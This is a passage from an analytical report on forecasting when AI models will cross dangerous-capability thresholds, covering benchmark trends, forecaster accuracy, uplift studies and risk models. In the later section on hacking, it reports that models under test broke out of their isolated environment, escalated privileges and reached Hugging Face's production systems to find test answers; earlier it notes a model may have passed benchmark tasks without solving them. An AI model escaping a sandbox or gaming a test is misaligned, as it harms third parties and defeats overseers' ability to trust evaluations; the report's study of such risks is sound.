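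Such disagreements are common. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, while Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs and attributed the gap to differences in test settings. The gap is 0.42 in log-odds, or nearly four months of progress at the drift used above. In the back-test, the starting score for GPQA Diamond comes from Epoch AI and the final one from OpenAI, so part of the gain may come from the change of tester. This probably doesn't affect the two answers, because Epoch AI had measured a score above 80% by the spring of 2025, and even OpenAI's figure is below 95%.

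Test software can also change partway through a series. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded the tools, environments and token limits in its SWE-bench Verified runs, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page notes that scores improved significantly. A forecaster who joined the old and new scores would have recorded the improvement as a sudden jump in ability. Better testing may also explain some of the gain of 2.1 on Cybench, because few testers had run the strongest agents on it by the end of 2024.

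Faulty tasks may partly explain the small gain on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of its tasks are faulty. If the true ceiling were 90%, the gain from 71.7% to 80.9% would be 0.8 in log-odds instead of 0.5. But Claude Mythos later scored 93.9%, so either the ceiling is above 90% or the model passed some tasks without solving them properly.

The slow stretch on this benchmark was also a poor guide to what came next. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* points out that five successive Claude results, from 72.7% to 81.4%, spanned nine months and together gained less than any earlier jump. In log-odds, the gain was 0.5, or about 0.7 a year. Log-odds then rose by another 0.5 in about two months, when Claude Opus 4.7 reached 87.6%.

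### Why twelve questions count as fewer

Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Krakauer found an average correlation of 0.82 between models' scores on eight benchmarks. On five benchmarks with complete results for 19 models, a single general factor explained 90% of the variation.

If n forecasts have errors with the same correlation ρ between every pair, their average error is as uncertain as the average of

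n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. With six benchmarks and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.7 forecasts. With a correlation of 0.82, it is 1.2.

Krakauer's figure probably overstates the problem. It is based on models released over several years, and later models are better at almost everything, which raises the correlation between any two tests. Scores on two benchmarks can both rise for years but depart from their trends at different times. Krakauer also found that the average correlation fell to 0.43 among models released after September 2024, though only four models had the necessary scores.

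The six gains in 2025 averaged 1.35, almost exactly the drift of 1.34 estimated from GPQA Diamond. This match is weaker evidence than six independent confirmations would be, because all six gains come from the same year. If 2025 had brought a second breakthrough like reasoning models, or a shortage of computing power, most of the errors would have been in the same direction. One year gives only one observation of that shared error, which isn't enough to estimate how large it usually is.

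The accuracy of a forecast can depend heavily on which year it covers. In Epoch AI's data for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which include models from 2023 to 2026, the record on 31 August 2024 was 130.0 and had risen by about 2.6 points a year since GPT-4. Extending that pace gives 132.6 for the end of August 2025, but the actual record was 150.0. By the end of 2024, the first reasoning models had arrived, the record was 142.7 and the average pace since GPT-4 was 9.1 points a year. Extending that pace gives 151.8 for the end of 2025, when the actual record was 155.1.

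The same method therefore misses by 17 points from one date and by 3 from the other. The end of 2024 was a favourable time to start a back-test, because the largest change of pace in the record had just happened and was already visible in the scores. (Even this comparison flatters the forecaster slightly, since Epoch AI calculated the old scores with later data.)

### Benchmark histories are a selected sample

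People who build benchmarks know roughly what current models can do. They have little use for a test that models already pass, or for one on which every model will score zero for years. So they tend to choose tasks just beyond the reach of the best models, where scores have much room to rise and are likely to. Krakauer adds that developers then train their models for well-known benchmarks, which makes scores rise faster.

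The back-test's overall crossing rate of 50% mostly reflects how hard benchmark designers made their tests and where the proxy lines were drawn. Developers and regulators don't choose capability thresholds for their closeness to current models, so a threshold may be one model release away or ten years away. Using the 50% rate as the starting probability for a new capability threshold would therefore be a mistake.

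Results can also be missing once models score near the top of a benchmark. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in March 2023. Epoch AI's table of scores for interpreting its index contains GSM8K results for many models released up to September 2024 but none for later models, although it covers other benchmarks for another year. The table therefore can't be used to check a 2024 forecast of whether a model would reach 97% within a year.

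Treating such a question as a "no" would make a good forecast look too optimistic. Leaving it out would keep mainly the benchmarks that were still in the middle of their rise, where the log-odds scale works best and faulty benchmark questions matter least. Keeping only the questions that already have an answer would include too many crossings, because a line reached early in the year is recorded as a "yes" even if testing stops in the summer, while a line not reached by then has no answer.

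The back-test avoids that last bias by including only benchmarks with scores for the whole of 2025. This excluded two of Epoch AI's other series, Aider Polyglot (a programming test) and SimpleBench (a test of common sense), because their available scores end in the summer of 2025. It also made the sample smaller, leaving largely benchmarks that someone chose for a forecasting survey because they expected the scores to change.

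### What the errors can rule out

As in elections, the sizes of the misses are more informative than the twelve yes-or-no answers. Gains on the six benchmarks differed from the expected 1.34 by −0.8, +0.8, +0.8, −0.6, −0.2 and +0.1. The typical miss was 0.6, which is compatible with the assumed standard deviation of 0.81.

The six misses are too large to be compatible with a much narrower forecast. If the true standard deviation were 0.3, three of the six would be more than 2.5 standard deviations from the forecast, and a bell curve produces a miss that large only about once in 80 tries. A forecast made at the end of 2024 that gave a typical benchmark's gain over the next year a standard deviation of 0.3 would therefore have been badly overconfident. The Brier score barely reflects this, since the narrower forecast scores 0.13, only slightly worse than the wider forecast's 0.11.

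The results are also strong evidence against assuming that records will stand and against extrapolating scores linearly in percentage points. They provide little evidence that the crossing formula beats the rule of 83% and 17%. The difference between their Brier scores varied so much across benchmarks that establishing an advantage of this size would take about 46 independent benchmarks.

Small probabilities remain almost untested. The lowest probability in the back-test was 7%, on two questions, and neither line was reached. If the true chance had been 25% for each, and the two benchmarks were independent, there would still have been a 56% chance of reaching neither line. The result therefore can't be used to distinguish a 7% risk from a 25% risk, a difference that could decide whether a developer starts building safeguards.

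All twelve questions also had a lead time of one year, so they can't test three-month forecasts, where the level error dominates. Testing those forecasts requires knowing the best available score on a particular day, but most public tables date a result by the model's release rather than the day somebody ran the test. A model released in March may have no published score until June, so a back-test that uses the March date gives the forecaster information that nobody had yet.

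The cleanest remedy is to record forecasts before the results exist. Every quarter, a forecaster could publish three-month and twelve-month probabilities for the same 20 benchmarks, with the starting scores, the drift and the rules for settling each question. Someone would also have to keep running the tests after the best models pass 90%, when developers usually lose interest. After two years there would be 160 forecasts at each lead time. They would overlap and share many errors, but nobody could have chosen the lines, the starting scores or the scale after seeing the results.

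## How well have human forecasters done?

People were recording predictions of benchmark scores well before 2025, and the early ones were mostly too low. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the highest scores that AI models would reach by June 2022. Their median forecast for MATH, a set of competition maths problems, was 12.7%, and the record was 50.3%. Their median forecast for MMLU, an exam-style test of 57 subjects, was 57.1%, and the record was 67.5%. In log-odds, these forecasts were too low by 1.9 and 0.4.

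The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger contest between June and October 2022. Its 169 participants included subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate predictions. The two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. But participants underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and a reading test called QuALITY, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* adds that superforecasters underestimated AI progress most. They may have expected slow change because that habit works well in geopolitics.

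### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran a survey about the coming year from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. It recruited most of its 421 respondents through X and its own newsletter, so they were not a cross-section of AI experts. About three quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

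Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results. The last column below converts each miss to log-odds, using a ceiling of 1.82 for RE-Bench. A plus sign means that models did better than the median forecast.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result | Miss in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.07 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | −0.55 |
| Cybench | 62% | 82% | +1.03 |
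| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | +0.57 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | +0.03 |

The forecasters' typical miss was 0.58. On the same five benchmarks, the crossing formula's central forecasts typically missed by 0.67, but the difference depends on a disputed starting score. In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) excluded o3's 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified because they understood it to be the best of five attempts per problem. Under their rules, the record in December 2024 was 62%. If the formula starts from 62%, its typical miss is also 0.58.

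The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI announced o3's results while the survey was open. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30 points too low, and the median after it was about 10 points too high. The overall median was close to the result only because it included forecasts from both periods.

Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations respondents gave and suggested two reasons for the large miss on Cybench, the hacking test. Some people reasoned from how hard the tasks seemed instead of extending the trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would bring more scrutiny. A third reason is that the survey listed an outdated record of 35% as the starting score. The US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1, as Binksmith and colleagues later learned. That gap is 0.42 in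 log-odds, about two fifths of the miss.

Respondents could also give 80% intervals. On the five benchmarks, these contained the result 81% of the time on average, ranging from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified. That is good calibration, though fewer than 150 people gave a valid interval for each question, and all the misses on Cybench came from the same result. Respondents did worse outside benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the figure was $30.4 billion, which only 58% of the intervals contained.

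People who expected human-level machines by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts than the rest but were about equally accurate. The *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* from Metaculus, a forecasting site, has forecasts for the same questions, possibly made later in the year. These were closer to the actual result on Cybench, at 73.9%, but much too high on FrontierMath, at 59.8%.

### The questions about OpenAI's risk levels

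The survey also asked whether OpenAI would report higher levels of danger by the end of 2025, which is the closest thing to a direct test of probabilities of crossing capability thresholds. OpenAI's original 2023 framework rated models as Low, Medium, High or Critical in four areas, before accounting for safeguards.

| Area | Rise in question | Median probability | Result | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
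| Cybersecurity | Low to Medium | 60% | yes | 0.16 |
| Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to High | 30% | yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy | Low to Medium | 65% | yes | 0.12 |
| Persuasion | Medium to High | 40% | OpenAI removed the category | – |

The three squared gaps average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave these three probabilities would expect a score of 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.08, so 0.26 is within the normal range. If the events were independent, the forecasts implied a 12% chance that all three would happen. Forecasts of 90% for each would have implied a 73% chance, about six times as high. This is modest evidence that the forecasts were too low, and it is weaker because all three ratings came from one company in one year.

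The score also depends on how the organisers judged one question. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced its framework with one that tracked biological and chemical dangers differently. The next month, Binksmith and colleagues expected to mark the weapons question as ambiguous, but they eventually marked it "yes". Without that question, the Brier score would have been 0.14, which looks like a good result.

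The weapons question was the survey's only resolved forecast of a capability threshold in the sense used here, and the median respondent gave it a 30% chance. The 2023 framework required safeguards for released models rated High or Critical, but not for those rated Medium. The two Medium ratings, both given by April 2025, went to o3-mini and a research tool called Deep Research.

### Why the forecasters missed the biological crossing

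A model could reach the High level for weapons either by enabling an expert to develop a new kind of threat or by helping people with basic training, such as an introductory university biology course, to create a threat. Many respondents argued that developing a new kind of threat was too hard for a model. Epoch AI thinks they were right about that, but GPT-5.2 seems to have reached the level the second way.

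When either of two conditions is enough, a crossing is at least as likely as the likelier condition. A forecaster who gives the new threat a 5% chance and help for beginners a 50% chance has to give the crossing at least a 50% chance, however implausible the new threat is. Writing down a probability for each condition would have made this mistake harder to make.

Some respondents may also have expected OpenAI to avoid reporting a higher level. Epoch AI considers this a small part of the explanation, since OpenAI had the same incentive in the other areas.

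Specialists have made a similar mistake about timing. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters predicted when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most said after 2030, but o3 had done it by April 2025, so they were wrong by more than five years.

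The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, but thought it would be five times as high, at 1.5%, if AI matched the virologists. The experts expected AI to take years to reach that level.

Forecasters made the opposite error about how much AI would help with laboratory work. Active Site, a non-profit that tests AI in biology, gave 153 beginners eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports what 77 forecasters had expected. The percentages are the share of beginners who would finish all three main tasks.

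| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters came closest, although the differences between forecaster groups were not statistically significant. Of the about 77 people in each half of the trial, roughly five succeeded without AI and four with it. The median forecast of 27% would have meant about 21 successes with AI, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the error.

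After learning the result, the median forecaster expected 7% of beginners with AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat, and the middle half of the answers lay between 6% and 7.5%. That 1.5-point range is narrower than the 2.5-point standard error of the original 5.2% success rate, so the forecasters agreed more closely than the evidence justified.

These two studies don't support a single correction for all biological forecasts. Forecasters expected the test result much later than it came, but they overestimated the practical help. Raising every forecast would correct the first error but make the second worse.

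### Forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra came third in the 2025 survey. In January, Cotra forecast on the blog Planned Obsolescence that METR's longest time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours. By early March, Cotra's guess had risen to more than 100 hours, according to another post on the blog.

METR's November figure of 27 hours is almost two doublings below the revised guess from March. Unlike the January forecast, which was about a published figure, the March guess was about the models' true ability, which Cotra doubted METR could still measure. Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of their November report that capabilities are becoming harder to measure, so the 27-hour figure cannot show whether the March guess was too high.

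Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, did slightly worse on the published figure. Early in the year, traders in *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* gave a 53% chance of passing 20 hours and a 34% chance of passing 24 hours.

A panel of experts and superforecasters more clearly underestimated progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey run from 20 April to 11 May. It asked how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The record at the time was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

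The panellists' median forecast of 3.4 hours for the end of December, up from 1.5 hours on 20 April, implies a doubling about every seven months, which is METR's original long-run pace. The four-month doubling time that METR had estimated in February would have given a forecast of 6.4 hours.

In January, Cotra also gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of 2026, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. In Cotra's interim assessment of 13 August (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), AI had clearly managed two of the easier tasks, including the hardest problem at that summer's International Mathematical Olympiad, and probably a third. It had not clearly managed any of the harder ones, though Cotra thought recent AI proofs had met the spirit of one, producing a publishable mathematics paper.

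Cotra concluded that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted. The count alone doesn't show this, because the forecasts implied about five successes by the end of the year, and three or four by mid-August is roughly on pace. Cotra also notes that tasks that are easy to specify, as these had to be, tend to be easier for AI.

For more extreme events, we can only compare how forecasters have revised their estimates. In January, Cotra gave a 10% chance that by the end of 2026 the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its pace on relevant benchmarks. Other forecasters told Cotra that this seemed high, but by March it felt about right to Cotra again. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raises the probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under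 30%, and warns that such guesses are unstable.

AI Futures Project has been wrong in both directions. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at roughly 65% of the pace in its scenario. But in August 2026, even its most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's findings at Anthropic imply a factor of 1.7. If METR is right, the forecast was badly wrong, but METR's own range for the whole speed-up is 1.3 to 3, so the error may have been much smaller.

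AI Digest has repeated its survey for 2026. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* was open for answers until 25 January, and the final results won't be known until the end of the year.

### Should judgement change the statistical forecast?

For the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey, averaging the median human forecast with the crossing formula's statistical forecast in log-odds was no more accurate than using the human forecast alone. The average had a typical miss of 0.60, compared with 0.58 for the survey and 0.67 for the formula. Averaging helped little because both forecasts were too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on Cybench and OSWorld. Their errors had a correlation of about 0.86, so averaging could remove only about 4% of the error.

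Using the human forecast as a prior, as if it were independent evidence, counts the trend twice, because people who forecast benchmarks mostly look at the same scores as the statistical model. An election model's prior, by contrast, adds facts that the polls don't contain. The human forecast can also pull the result toward an outdated pace of progress. In the illustrative forecast for a time horizon of 160 hours, the chance of a crossing within 12 months is 70% at the recent pace and 28% at the seven-month doubling time that the expert panel's answers implied. Giving each pace equal weight lowers the forecast from 70% to 49%.

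Judgement is more useful for facts that the scores don't contain. For example, when OpenAI released Deep Research in early 2025, it wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. Suppose, using invented percentages, that a company makes such a statement before 60% of crossings that happen within the year, and in 15% of cases where no crossing follows. The statement is then four times as likely if a crossing is coming. A forecaster who started at 30%, or odds of 3 to 7, should move to odds of 12 to 7, which is 63%.

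A forecaster also needs judgement to predict what a company will do with its thresholds, because that can't be estimated from benchmark trends. Within a few months of the 2025 survey, OpenAI had dropped one of the four risk areas and redefined another. If a model has a 60% chance of gaining an ability, and the company has an 85% chance of keeping the threshold and reporting the crossing, the chance of a reported crossing is 51%.

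It also helps to ask for judgements before the evidence arrives. METR (2025), working with the Forecasting Research Institute, asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how likely certain events would be if particular test results came in. For example, they were asked how likely AI progress would be to more than triple in speed if AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027. Answering such questions in advance lets forecasters plan how to respond to a surprising result, and makes it harder to adjust their judgements afterwards to fit a view they favour.

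The forecaster should publish the statistical probability, the adjusted one and the reason for the difference, so that others can score both. Small adjustments are hardly worth making, because it takes so many questions to find out whether they help. If the true chance is 60%, moving a forecast from 50% to 60% improves the expected Brier score by only 0.01, and the average gain would need nearly 400 independent questions to reach twice its standard error. Moving from 20% to 60% improves the expected score by 0.16, and about 24 questions would be enough.

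## Does crossing the benchmark line mean that a model is dangerous?

The benchmark line is only a proxy for a dangerous ability. A model can reach the line without having the ability, for example by memorising the answers, or have the ability while still scoring below the line. A forecast of danger therefore needs both the chance that the score reaches the line and the chance that the model has the ability, given its score.

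Let S mean that the frontier score reaches the line by the forecast date, and let D mean that some model has the dangerous ability by then. The two combine as

P(D) = P(S) × P(D given S) + P(not S) × P(D given not S).

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of reaching the benchmark line. Suppose also that it has a 60% chance of having the dangerous ability if it reaches the line, and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance that it has the ability is then 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25, or 25%.

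A forecaster who stops after the first product gets 18% and leaves out every case in which a model becomes dangerous before reaching the line. In this example, those cases make up 28% of all dangerous cases. Astra was such a case for anyone who had set the line at 60% on ExploitGym, because OpenAI judged the model Critical when it scored 42.4%.

The 60% and the 10% have to come from comparing benchmark scores with what models can do outside the test, not from trends in the scores.

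### Tasks that need judgement

Most tasks behind METR's time horizons have answers a computer can check. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues added some that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

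A model with a time horizon of 27 hours can complete a day or more of well-specified work and still be poor at deciding what work is worth doing. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers criticised the agents' research judgement. When the company sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, the researchers credited those ideas to people. But they also said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so this weakness may not last.

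A model's poor judgement lowers the probability that it is dangerous, but how much depends on the wording of the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for AI research can be met if models replace all of the company's researchers or if AI progress doubles. Poor judgement is strong evidence that models can't replace all the researchers, but weak evidence that progress won't double, because people can choose the experiments while models do most of the remaining work.

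### Naam's comparison with company data

The technology writer Ramez Naam has made the most quantitative case that time horizons overstate practical ability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons at 80% success with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. The benchmark-based horizon was 33 times as long as the one based on OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one based on Google's. At METR's current doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 33 corresponds to about 18 months of progress.

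Naam extrapolated the time horizons in this comparison from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, to estimate what METR would find. The factors of 33 and 41 are for the models that the companies used. Naam also gives much larger factors, 133 and 177, for the best model available on 1 September, with an estimated 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours. That estimate looks too high, because METR's November figure of 27 hours is for 50% success, and a model's 80% time horizon is always shorter than its 50% one.

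Dividing 26.7 hours by 133 and by 177 shows that Naam took the companies' own 80% time horizons to be about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates that allow a rough check of OpenAI's figure. The Rundown AI reports these rates for two ranges of task length. The tasks are research tasks that staff gave to agents, and a task counts as a success if the agent finished it without anyone stepping in. The last two rows below are a new calculation that fits a logistic curve like METR's through the two rates, placing each at the geometric midpoint of its range (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

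| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 16 minutes for October is close to Naam's 12. *AI and Biological Risk*, a 2025 forecast of when AI would reach dangerous levels in biology, reports that the 80% time horizon in METR's data has historically been about a quarter of the 50% one. A quarter of 27 hours is nearly 7 hours, or about 25 times 16 minutes, so Naam's factor of 33 is plausible.

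It is also sensitive to small changes in the success rate on longer tasks, because the fitted curve has to extend from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If that success rate were 37% instead of 35%, the 80% time horizon would be 10 minutes, and if it were 33%, it would be 24 minutes. The 50% time horizon barely changes, and at 50%, METR's and OpenAI's figures differ by a factor of about 12.

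For Google, the factor of 41 depends on Naam's calculation. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is consistent with it, finding no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and noting that people remain involved even where AI automates some components. But that finding is about the pace of research, so it can't confirm a time horizon of 9 minutes.

### The best reply to Naam

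METR's tasks and the companies' tasks differ in what counts as success. METR's are self-contained and well specified, with clear criteria that software can check. OpenAI counts an agent as having failed if its work is good but needs one correction. Some requests may also be impossible, or too vague to complete without asking a question. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to the comparison.

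A few such tasks can greatly shorten the 80% time horizon. If a quarter of the delegated tasks (an invented figure) were impossible for any agent to finish unaided, measuring only the other three quarters would raise October's 80% time horizon from 16 minutes to nearly an hour. METR's figure would then be about 7 times as long instead of 25. Better models can't prevent failures caused by bad requests, so if the failures are mostly of this kind, that would also explain why the 80% time horizon hardly grew between March and October.

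METR and OpenAI may also measure human time differently. A two-hour task on METR's scale takes two hours for someone with little background in the project, such as a new hire. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own researchers, who know the code, the same task would count as shorter. If a researcher needs a third of a newcomer's time, that alone would make the two estimates differ by a factor of three.

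A model's time horizon also depends on the mix of tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. On the curve fitted above, that gap equals more than five doublings of task length, as much as Naam's whole factor of 33. The two kinds of task may also differ in length, which would account for part of the gap. METR never offered the time horizon as a measure of all work. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined the limits of a task set drawn from software and research. The paper found similar exponential trends in other fields but at different levels, and METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders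 of magnitude.

OpenAI's figures give mixed support to Naam's broader claim that real ability is also growing much more slowly than forecasts assume. The implied 80% time horizon grew by only a quarter in seven months, but the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold. That is a doubling every five months, not much slower than METR's doubling time of 3.6 months. OpenAI's staff also changed what they delegated over the period, so better choices of task may explain part of the improvement, and harder requests may hide part of the agents' real progress.

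These replies can narrow the gap considerably, but they probably can't close it. Anyone who uses a time horizon as a proxy for practical research ability should expect models to reach the score before they have the ability.

### When the ability comes before the score

In hacking, the evidence points the other way. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed how its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the models were looking for the answers to the test. They got out of their isolated test environment, exploited an unknown flaw, gave themselves higher privileges and moved from system to system until they reached Hugging Face's production infrastructure.

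A score from that test would have been useless, because the models had cheated. The break-in was much better evidence of what they could do to a real company. It did not prove that they had reached the Critical level, which requires attacks on many hardened systems, but 17 days later OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that level for Astra.

A hacking benchmark can closely resemble real hacking because hacking takes place entirely on computers. In biology, even excellent instructions from a model still need somebody to carry them out. The best evidence there comes from uplift studies, which compare what people achieve with and without AI.

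CSIS cites a study in which people without expertise tried to write a workable protocol for recovering a virus. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of success of those with only the internet. (If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, 34% of the AI group would have.) Someone who dismissed high scores on biology tests as book knowledge would have underestimated this effect. Forecasters had similarly underestimated how soon models would match expert virologists.

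The advantage on paper did not carry over to the laboratory in Active Site's trial, where beginners with AI succeeded 0.8 times as often as those without it. But so few people succeeded in either group that this ratio is very uncertain, and a standard calculation gives a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 2.8. The trial is therefore good evidence against a fivefold improvement but poor evidence against a doubling. Newer models may also help more than those in the trial.

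A trial of beginners also can't measure how much AI helps experts. CSIS reports that in August 2026, researchers used AI models trained on genomes to generate thousands of designs for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. The project needed specialists, a well-equipped laboratory and custom-trained models, so it provides little evidence about what novices could do. But a forecaster who tracked only chatbots' scores on virology questions would have missed this result.

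Even a study designed to measure uplift needs a line, and the line can be hard to defend. In a trial of how much Claude Opus 4 helped people plan the acquisition of a biological weapon, Anthropic set the line for significant risk at a fivefold improvement. The model gave a 2.53-fold improvement. *AI and Biological Risk* points out that the group without the model scored 25%, so a fivefold improvement would have required a score of 125%. Either the scale went above 100% or no model could have reached the line. Anthropic called the risk acceptable but could not rule out that the model had reached the capability threshold.

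### Risk models that turn a score into expected harm

A model can have a dangerous capability without causing harm. CSIS describes the difference using a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular group, and the ladder is what the group already has, including money, materials and expertise. AI adds rungs to the ladder, and the same model may bring a trained team to the gate while a novice remains far below it.

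A quantitative risk model divides an attack into steps, estimates the chance of success at each step with and without AI, and multiplies the chances in each case. Here is an invented example of a criminal group attacking a company. The right-hand column assumes the group has a model that scores 60% on a hacking benchmark.

| Step | Without AI | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Find a usable flaw | 20% | 60% |
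| Get in and spread | 50% | 75% |
| Avoid detection | 40% | 40% |
| Cause serious damage | 50% | 50% |
| Whole attack | 2% | 9% |

The model makes a successful attack 4.5 times as likely. If groups like this one make ten attempts a year and each success costs $50 million, the expected damage rises from $10 million a year to $45 million. Even if the model made the first two steps certain to succeed, the whole attack would work only 20% of the time, because the model doesn't affect the rest of the attack.

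The right-hand column provides the link to the benchmark. Few attacks are documented well enough to show how success varies with the attacker's AI model, so experts usually estimate the numbers. The modeller shows them which benchmark tasks a model can solve and asks how much such a model would help an attacker at each step. Repeating the question for models that score 40%, 60% and 80% gives a rough curve relating score to harm.

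The $45 million estimate has a very wide range because it is the product of four uncertain quantities: the number of attempts, the success rate without AI, the improvement from AI and the damage per attack. If each could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and the errors are independent, the product could be wrong by a factor of four, giving a range of $11 million to $180 million. If all four errors go the same way, the factor is 16 and the range is $3 million to $720 million. This is plausible, because an expert who overrates AI at one step is likely to overrate it at the others.

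In its biosecurity survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked directly how a test result would change the yearly risk of a catastrophe, without going through the separate steps. The table gives the median answers reported in *AI and Biological Risk*.

| Supposed result | Biology experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 0.38% |
| AI matches a top team of experts on the virology test | 1.5% | 0.7% |
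| AI helps 10% of non-experts to make influenza virus, writes plausible attack plans and helps non-experts obtain dangerous DNA 90% of the time | 2.3% | 3% |

For the virology test, the experts raised their risk estimate by 1.2 percentage points, nearly four times the superforecasters' 0.3. For the practical results, the increases were much closer, at 2.0 and 2.6 points. The two groups seem to agree fairly well on how dangerous the practical ability would be, but they disagree about how strongly a high test score indicates that ability.

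Ten years without a catastrophe would hardly help us choose between risk estimates of 1.5% and 0.3% a year. The chance of getting through those ten years without one would be 86% if the true annual risk were 1.5%, and 97% if it were 0.3%.

### When the line should be a range

A single cutoff score is appropriate when the question is about a published score. It is also good enough when the test is nearly the dangerous act itself, as when OpenAI's experts tested Astra against a hardened browser. Otherwise, the chance of danger rises gradually with the score, and a forecast should reflect that. The next table divides the example from the start of this section into finer score bands.

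| Score on the forecast date | Chance of this score | Chance that the ability is present | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 45% | 5% | 2.3% |
| 50–60% | 25% | 20% | 5.0% |
| 60–70% | 18% | 50% | 9.0% |
| Above 70% | 12% | 80% | 9.6% |

The products add up to 26%. With a single line at 60%, 28% of the danger occurs below the line, and 38% of crossings are false alarms. Lowering the line to 50% reduces the missed danger to 9% but raises the share of false alarms to 57%. At 70%, 20% of crossings are false alarms, but 63% of the danger occurs below the line.

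Some of Anthropic's biology tests already use two cutoffs. If a model scores below the lower one, the company can rule the ability out, and if it scores above the higher one, the company assumes the ability is there. For scores in between, it has to decide using other evidence. METR (2026) also weighed several kinds of evidence when it assessed whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could speed up AI research. It used a questionnaire, an interview with a member of Anthropic's staff, Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks and its own knowledge of earlier models. It also ran a few tests itself, including one of open-ended research.

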